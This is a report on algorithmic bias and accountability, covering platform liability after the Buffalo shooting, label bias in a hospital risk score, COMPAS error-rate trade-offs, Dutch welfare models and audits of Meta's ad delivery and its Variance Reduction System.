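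Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, thought a jury should decide what was foreseeable. In her view, jurors could ask whether mass shootings had become common enough to put companies on notice that defective products, sold without warnings, might help trigger one. She wrote that neither federal nor state law obliged the court to "slam the courthouse door" on the families, according to a Reuters report, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (Dunya News, 2026). She also cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" and wrote that his mental health had "seriously degraded".

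The disagreement is partly about how specifically a company must be able to foresee the harm. Suppose that one user in 50 million commits a racist mass shooting each year. A company with 200 million users could not identify the attackers in advance, and an attack by any particular user would be extraordinary, but the company could expect about four attacks a year and be almost certain of at least some. Rivera's approach would let jurors consider this overall risk, and they might also have weighed the internal warnings at Facebook about extremist groups. But the expected four would include people who would have attacked without the platform, so a company could foresee violence among its users without foreseeing that its design would cause it.

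The ruling did not decide whether ranking played a part in the attack. The companies asked for dismissal at the outset, so the judges had to assume that the families' allegations were true, and the case ended before a trial could examine what each platform had recommended to Gendron.

The day after the decision, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for one victim's family, said they were assessing their legal options, according to Peltz. Those options are narrow because the ruling on Meta, Alphabet and Reddit rests on New York's law of causation, which the US Supreme Court does not normally review. ABC News' *Federal death penalty trial of Buffalo mass murderer Payton Gendron* (2026) reports that Gendron's federal trial, in which he has pleaded not guilty and could be sentenced to death, was due to open on 7 December. That trial will not decide whether the companies are liable.

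### What US law leaves open

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers recommendations. *Gonzalez v Google* (2023), brought by the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, raised the question, but the Court sent the case back without answering it. In *Twitter v Taamneh*, decided the same day, it ruled unanimously that platforms had not aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul merely by hosting and recommending the group's material. The justices stressed that the algorithms had treated this material like any other. That reasoning is little help to a plaintiff who claims that an engagement formula is dangerous because it treats all content alike.

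The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed in the Buffalo case, which proposes a compromise between full immunity and none. Under this compromise, a platform that recommends harmful content keeps its immunity unless it contributes materially to the harm in some way beyond amplifying that content. The Court of Appeals did not need to decide how far immunity extends for the companies against which it dismissed claims on causation grounds.

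Claims by users who say that a platform harmed them directly have a better chance. The New York majority limited its ruling to cases like Buffalo, where the design allegedly harmed the gunman and he then harmed others. Halligan wrote that she had "little doubt" a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to young users' mental health. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to halt thousands of such lawsuits against Meta, TikTok and others (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026). The court held that the companies had appealed too early. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, it reasoned that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not protect a company from being sued. The Appellate Division had taken nearly the opposite view in the Buffalo case, holding that courts should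 dismiss such claims early to spare companies years of litigation.

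## Audits of risk scores trained on historical records

The lawsuits over the Buffalo attack ended before anyone could compare what the platforms recommended with what followed. Auditors of a risk score can often compare scores with outcomes, because institutions that score people usually also record what happens to them. For example, hospitals have patients' later test results and courts have records of later arrests. But these records can contain the bias the auditors are looking for.

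### A hospital score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients for them. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using information that outsiders rarely get: the software's inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, its scores and the patients' later medical records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

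The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

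The software did not use race. Its bias came from its label, the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the care that Black patients receive. Because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, an accurate forecast of cost understated their needs, a problem known as label-choice bias.

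An audit that compared only selection rates would have missed the bias against Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the score would have appeared to favour them.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

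### Two equally ill patients

In an invented example, two patients have the same four chronic conditions, and a programme accepts anyone whose predicted annual cost is above $8,000. One patient lives near a clinic and receives $2,250 of care a year for each condition, or $9,000 in total. The other lives far away, misses appointments and receives $1,800 for each, or $7,200. A model that predicted both costs accurately would accept the first patient and reject the second, so a more accurate model can make the disparity worse.

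A model that predicts both bills perfectly selects only the first patient. The second would need a fifth condition to qualify.

Now suppose the model uses the patients' diagnoses but not where they live. If half the patients with these conditions live far away, it predicts the average, $8,100, for both, and both get help. When engineers add the distance to the clinic, the cost predictions improve and the second patient no longer gets help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* makes the general point that when a label is biased, extra information can make a score better at predicting the label and worse at predicting the outcome people care about.

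### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
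| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and the group still accounted for much of the hospital's spending. These results are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve than the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which a working model has to forecast.

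Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from each score band at the same rates, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

The researchers had no contact with the developer until they finished their analysis. The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result, finding that at equal scores Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The developer kept the same patients, inputs and training process, so the improvement came from the new label.

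### Amazon's hiring tool

The evidence on Amazon's hiring software is much thinner because it comes from people who worked on the project, not from an audit. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the effort. From 2014, a team built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

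By 2015, Amazon had realised that its hiring software was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Goodman explains in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges. Amazon edited the software to treat such terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the software would not discriminate in other ways. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a version of the Reuters story, adds that the results were almost random.

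A shortage of women's CVs need not by itself lead a hiring model to penalise the word "women's", though people often blame it. Suppose Amazon had hired 10% of the men who applied and 10% of the women. The word would then not have helped predict who was hired, however few women had applied. A model would learn to penalise it if recruiters had chosen a smaller share of the women than of the men, or if engineers had trained it to look for CVs that resembled most of the others. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened. Neutralising a few words would not have been enough in either case, because hobbies, colleges and even choice of verbs can also indicate an applicant's gender.

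### PredPol's predictions in use

In December 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo published an analysis of more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had sent to 38 American police forces and sheriff's offices. Reporters had found the predictions on an unsecured server. Lum and Isaac's Oakland study had not used any predictions sent to police. The software made more predictions for areas with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and richer, and some went years without one.

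PredPol answered that the data were incomplete and that its software used crimes reported by victims, which it considered less open to police bias than arrests. Using such reports weakens the feedback loop in the urn model, but they are still an imperfect measure of crime because some victims are less likely to report than others. The Markup cited federal surveys in which white victims of violent crime were less likely to call the police than Black or Latino victims. If so, a mostly white neighbourhood would have fewer recorded crimes than an equally violent neighbourhood that is mostly Black or Latino.

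The analysis shows where the software directed patrols, but not whether those places had more crime than the records suggested or fewer predictions than they should have had. In the 11 cities that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the targeted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. Officers may often have ignored the predictions, or been patrolling those areas anyway.

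### COMPAS and two kinds of error

COMPAS is a commercial score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which describes the method behind a 2016 investigation, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. The developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest as reoffending.

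The dispute that followed turned on four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who have a new arrest.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score had flagged as risky.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had rated low.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.

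| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica and Northpointe cited different figures, both accurate. ProPublica focused on error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that such a score meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people who received one were rearrested, whatever their race.

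*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, which raised the base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

### Why the score could not satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities are tied together:

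FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate.

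If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an invented case with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged, without a new arrest | 200 | 160 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
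| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

Suppose a court wants to lower Group A's false positive rate to 26.7% and keep the predictive value at 60%. It could then wrongly flag only 133 people in Group A and correctly flag only 200, so the score would miss 60% of the group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Alternatively, with a more accurate score for Group A, the court could give both groups the same false positive rate (26.7%) and false negative rate (40%), but a flag would be right 69% of the time in Group A and 60% in Group B. Only a perfect score avoids this trade-off, because it has no false positives in either group.

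Different base rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If Black defendants had had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, their false positive rate under the formula would still be 38%, compared with 23.5% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the predictive value at the white level would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar result.

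Whether unequal error rates hurt people depends on what a court or hospital does with the score. Suppose a medium or high score adds 30 days in jail before trial. Among people who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would then spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants. If the score instead led to an offer of help, as it does in some probation programmes and in the hospital Obermeyer studied, the group with more false positives would receive more help.

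### When an arrest stands for a crime

All of these calculations use arrests as a stand-in for the crimes that courts want to know about. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as law-abiding had probably reoffended.

The difference between arrests and crimes matters most if police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another. Suppose 60% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. A real difference in crime and a difference in policing can therefore produce identical records, and a score can have equal predictive values for arrest while overstating one group's risk of crime. The example does not show that this happened in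 Broward County.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, say there is no easy solution to biased labels, because arrests and convictions are usually all anyone can observe. Developers often predict arrests for violent crime rather than for any crime, because they think police treat suspects more evenly when the offence is serious. But violent crime is rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent offence, so a less biased label may also produce more false alarms.

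### How equal error rates can hurt people

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that requiring courts to use risk scores with equal error rates, as many critics of COMPAS proposed, could harm members of every group. An error rate is an average over a group, so it depends on how many people in the group are near the cut-off as well as on how the software treats each person. To equalise error rates, an operator may have to treat low-risk people in one group as high-risk, or high-risk people as low-risk.

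Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, give a medical example using a risk score for lung cancer. Doctors might recommend a scan to anyone with a risk above 2%, the point at which the scan's benefits are expected to outweigh drawbacks such as unnecessary biopsies. With that cut-off, the score would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer but 10% of Black people with it. The table shows the cut-offs at which the score would miss about 15% of people with lung cancer in every group.

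| Group | Cancers missed with a 2% cut-off | Cut-off needed to miss about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

Under a rule that equalised error rates, a Black patient with a 2.2% risk would miss a scan that was likely to help, and a Hispanic patient with a 1.2% risk would get one that was likely to do more harm than good.

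This argument is convincing when the risk estimates are accurate and there are enough scans for everyone who would benefit, but much less so for a single cut-off on a biased score. The hospital Obermeyer studied treated patients with equal scores alike, so sicker Black patients lost places to healthier white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this limit and warn that a score can have equal predictive values across groups and still discriminate. For example, a bank could judge applicants only by their neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If people in each neighbourhood defaulted at similar rates regardless of race, the scores would look fair, but the bank would turn away creditworthy minority applicants who lived in poorer areas.

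### Labels, samples and protected traits

The remedy for a biased score depends on the source of the bias, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also stresses in discussing European AI law. When the label is wrong, more data of the same kind will not help. For example, the hospital software's developer found the same bias in 3.7 million patients that Obermeyer and colleagues had found in about 50,000.

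More data can help when the sample is skewed. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a study in which commercial software had difficulty identifying the gender of people with dark skin, possibly because the standard photograph collections included few photographs of dark-skinned people. The gender labels were correct, so the developers could improve the software by adding more such photographs.

Using a protected trait, such as sex or race, can make a score either more or less fair. Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

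The benefit of including a trait can also be small. Coots and colleagues compared two simple diabetes models, one with race and one without. The model with race was noticeably more accurate, but 94% of people received the same advice from both, and most of the rest were so close to the cut-off that a blood test would make little difference to them. By a rough measure of costs and benefits, including race improved the overall result by 0.2%. A hospital might reasonably decide that this improvement was not worth the risk of reinforcing false ideas about biology.

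The law often distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is using a protected trait to disadvantage someone. Indirect discrimination, which US law calls disparate impact, is applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In the leading American case, *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a school diploma for promotion. The Supreme Court held the rule unlawful whatever the company's motive, because it excluded most Black workers and had little to do with the job. A risk score that predicts hospital costs also looks neutral, and removing race from its inputs does not change its effect.

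### Nationality in a Dutch benefits model

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), from 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a model trained on past applications, some of which officials had judged incorrect. One of the model's inputs was a protected trait, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the risk score. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why the model had picked them.

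The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. The model was part of a much larger scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded that they repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Officials' other practices would have ruined families even without the risk score. They investigated all the parents who used certain childcare agencies, and they interpreted the law so strictly that parents might have to repay a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The model sent more foreign parents into this system, but the published evidence does not show how many would otherwise have escaped it.

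Removing nationality from the model would have ended the direct discrimination but might not have removed the bias. If officials had looked harder for mistakes in foreign parents' applications, they would have found more of them, and a model could have learned the same pattern from income, address or family size.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with "Smart Check", a model to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025, after the city gave them unusual access to it. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding nationality, gender and age, and learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, many of whom opposed the idea.

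In an early test, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, even though nationality was not an input. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which largely removed the difference in their test data.

In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and Dutch citizens and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers would have, and was no better at finding applications with real problems. Amsterdam dropped the project that November.

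The pilot was small, so some of the reversal may have been due to chance, but it still shows the limits of correcting error rates on old data. The new weights balanced errors among people the city had already investigated, who may have differed from later applicants. They also did not change the labels, so the model still learned from what earlier investigators had looked for and found. Amsterdam discovered this by running a pilot and was willing to stop, whereas the Dutch tax authority had used its model for years.

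### Whether health systems have changed their labels

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other developers would follow the example of the developer they had worked with. There is little public evidence on how many did. In their more recent review, Coots and colleagues still describe predicting medical expenses as "a common strategy" for choosing patients for extra care.

More hospitals now report testing their predictive models. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a University of Minnesota summary. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* gives figures of 82% and 74% for 2024, taken from a federal report. The two analyses may have counted differently, so the real increase could be smaller. The federal report, published by the US health technology office (ASTP, 2025), also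 found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models.

These figures do not show what the models predict. A hospital could test a cost model for bias and find that it forecasts Black and white patients' bills equally well. Obermeyer's hospital score would have passed that test. To find the problem, a hospital has to compare the scores with a separate measure of health. This comparison can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patient records to compare cost with chronic illness as labels, and identified cost as the biased one. But many hospitals do not choose the label. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their medical records system.

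Past spending is also the basis of much larger formulas, such as those the US government uses to set its payments to private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a scheme mainly for people over 65. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that researchers used claims from 4.3 million people to test two ways of making these payments fairer. One set spending targets for particular racial and ethnic groups, and the other adjusted the payments afterwards. These formulas determine how much insurers receive rather than which patients get a nurse, but they too can treat low spending as a sign of low need.

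Cardiology offers a clearer example of a changed label. Older American calculators predicted coronary heart disease, and later ones added strokes, but the main calculator still left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure and replace race as an input with a measure of local deprivation. According to research that Coots and colleagues cite, switching to them would make about 17 million fewer adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and Black adults would lose eligibility at a higher rate. That could be an improvement, because the previous calculator overestimated risk in every racial group, but eligibility figures don't measure whether patients would be healthier.

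## Outside tests of job, housing and education ranking

Auditors of the hospital score could compare it with patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely have comparable data from an advertising platform or a recruitment software company, so researchers submit pairs of nearly identical advertisements or résumés and compare the results.

### How an advertising auction chooses an audience

When Meta has a space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

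Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each user.

Suppose a warehouse advertises a job to every adult in a city and bids $5 per click. Meta's model predicts that a typical man has a 2% chance of clicking and a typical woman 1.6%. Leaving out the quality score, the ad is worth 10 cents when shown to a man and 8 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 5 to 11 cents, the job ad wins 83% of the auctions for men and 50% for women. With equal numbers of auctions for each, men get 62.5% of the showings, even though the employer targeted everyone and the model's predictions may have been accurate.

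Competition among advertisers can also skew who sees an ad. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. More men than women saw it, although women who saw it were no less likely to click. They attributed the gap to other advertisers paying more to reach women, so that a fixed budget reaches more men.

### Why researchers run ads in pairs

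A lopsided audience is weak evidence about the platform's predictions, because one group may have spent more time online that day or cost more to reach. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, controlled for these differences by running different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and comparing them.

If who is online and what rival advertisers pay affect both ads in the same proportion, each ad's ratio of Black to white viewers is k × r, where k is that shared effect and r is the platform's tendency to show that particular ad to Black users. Dividing one ad's ratio by the other's removes k.

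Suppose k is 0.5 because white users are online twice as much. An ad with an r of 1 reaches an audience that is 33% Black, and an ad with an r of 1.5 reaches one that is 43% Black. Comparing the two shows that the platform steered the second ad towards Black users more than it did the first, even though the second ad would seem to favour white people if looked at alone, because they make up 57% of its audience. Which ad, if either, the platform treated neutrally cannot be determined from this comparison.

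Ali and colleagues found large differences between the audiences of job ads with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers also ran ads with almost transparent pictures, which looked blank to people but could still be read by software. The audiences remained skewed, which suggests that the skew came from Meta's automated reading of the pictures rather than people's reactions to them.

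Facebook could defend these results by saying that lumber and cashier jobs call for different experience, so the software might have been finding qualified people. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) paired jobs with the same requirements at employers whose workforces differed, to test this explanation. One pair was delivery drivers at Domino's, who were more often men, and at Instacart, who were more often women. The other pairs were software engineers at two technology companies, and sales staff for cars and for jewellery.

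On Facebook, the audiences were skewed in the same direction as the existing workforces, and differences in qualifications could not explain the skew. The same method found no such skew on LinkedIn. LinkedIn's delivery may have been fairer, or any skew may have been too small for the experiment to detect, but the result suggests that a large skew is avoidable.

### For-profit colleges

Being shown an ad more often can be a disadvantage. Some American for-profit colleges have a record of leaving students with poor financial prospects, and such colleges have disproportionately aimed their marketing at racial minorities. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether Meta's software continued that pattern when the advertiser did not ask for it.

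The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online, part-time degrees and were not very selective, but the racial makeup of their students differed. At Strayer University, 79% of students were Black, compared with 7% at Colorado State University, the public college it was matched with.

Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build an audience of white people from one set of regions and Black people from another. A viewer's region then indicated their race. People in different regions may use Facebook differently, but that affects both ads in a pair.

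With neutral pictures, Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than ads for public colleges, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The difference grew when the researchers used pictures like those in the colleges' real ads. Meta's delivery was skewed in the same direction in a further test, which used three for-profit colleges that had faced action from the US Department of Education over predatory practices.

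Familiarity with a college, or family ties to it, might still explain some of the difference. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this by avoiding elite colleges and recruiting an audience from states with no particular connection to them. They attribute the difference to software that learns from how similar people behaved in the past. If for-profit colleges spent years courting Black students, that history makes a Black user look like a better prospect.

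### The 2022 settlement

In 2018, the US housing department accused Facebook of discriminatory housing advertising. The Justice Department took the case to court and settled it in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people resembling their existing customers, and to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

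The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the quantity that the VRS has to reduce. Start with everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Weight each person by how many ads they saw in that time, and work out each group's share. Then compare those shares with each group's share of the times Meta showed this ad, known as impressions. For sex, the formula is:

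Variance = ½ × (|men's expected share − men's actual share| + |women's expected share − women's actual share|)

If women's expected share is 50% and they get 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. The race calculation works the same way with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Meta estimates race from surnames and where people live, and adds statistical noise to protect privacy.

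Because of the weighting, the baseline can differ from each group's share of the people who fit the targeting. If equal numbers of men and women fit the targeting but men saw 60% of all ads in the past month, a housing ad has no variance when men receive 60% of its impressions.

Once an ad is running, the VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and applies a multiplier that raises or lowers Meta's bid for the next viewer. It uses a numerical summary of that person to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the ad's overall audience closer to the baseline. It doesn't receive the person's race or sex.

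The targets set the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance, and they rose in stages. The table covers ads with more than about 1,000 impressions. The results come from the first report by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Variance | Target, first period | Result, first period | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
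| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

The final targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower. Under either set of targets, nearly one in five housing ads could miss the 10% mark for race, with no limit on how far they missed it.

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the match mainly shows that Meta's arithmetic was right. Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the data, already totalled for each ad. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own, so it had little means of checking those totals.

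### Testing the remedy

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the VRS in 2025. They bought the same ad twice and labelled one copy as a housing ad to switch the system on. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget. The audiences came from voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They tested each of the six ads three times for race and three times for sex, which made 36 pairs.

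Without the VRS, variance for race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. The VRS brought it below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that used the VRS. Those ads therefore look close to the target partly because the estimate was based on them. But the researchers included a hair product ad that they expected to skew towards Black women and a golf ad that they expected to skew towards white men. These two ads would be unlikely to reach such similar audiences unless the system was working.

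Alongside this improvement, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average with the VRS on, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. The two copies of an ad had to use separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and competition from other advertisers could have differed between those audiences. Most of the 36 pairs nevertheless differed in the same direction.

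Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), but it seemed to have much less effect on those ads. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions. They received 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% when it had no label. This comparison comes from only three runs of one ad, but it suggests that Meta held itself to a looser standard where no court was enforcing one.

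### Impressions instead of people

The settlement was meant to widen access to housing, but its metric was shares of ad impressions. A platform can equalise those shares without showing the ad to any more people. Ebadolahi (2025) gives an extreme example in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a summary of the research for the civil rights group Upturn. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal impressions. If the baseline is also an even split, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad.

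In the warehouse example, Meta could equalise the audience by adding showings for the group that had fewer or by taking showings away from the group that had more. The second method is called levelling down.

| Change to bids | Auctions won, men | Auctions won, women | Men's share of impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Raise bids for women by 25% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| Cut bids for men by 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

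Both changes get the same score on the settlement's metric because both reduce the variance from 12.5% to zero. Raising the bids for women shows the job to more of them, but the ad has to beat more valuable rival ads, so the budget runs out sooner. Cutting the bids for men costs the employer nothing extra but does not help any women.

Real ads showed signs of levelling down. In four of the six hair product ad tests that the researchers examined closely, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Missing a hair product ad does little harm, but the same could happen with ads for flats, where missing one matters more.

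The targets also counted every ad equally, however many impressions it had, so a company could meet them on small campaigns and leave out the largest. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political ads, because Meta publishes spending data for those. Exempting the largest 19% of the ads would have exempted 79% of all impressions. The terms allowed this, but there is no evidence that Meta did it.

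The same team tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers could not do this for housing, because Meta does not let them target by race or, for these ads, by sex. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates it already makes. Setting budgets openly by race and sex might invite legal challenges, but the result shows that the higher cost of a more balanced audience came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

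Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), a remedy for its ad ranking system, had a narrow metric of its own. Meta met the published targets, but the average ad reached fewer people.

### After 27 June 2026

Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether the VRS kept running after that date. Austin's post was last updated in December 2023. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the latest revised in December 2024.

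*Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), a notice to software developers published a month after the deadline, still treats housing, employment and financial ads as special categories but does not mention the VRS. In developer documentation, Meta generally fixes the audience for these ads at all genders and ages 18 to 65 and over. This indirect evidence suggests that Meta still limits what advertisers may choose, but it is unclear whether the limits on what its own software may do remain.

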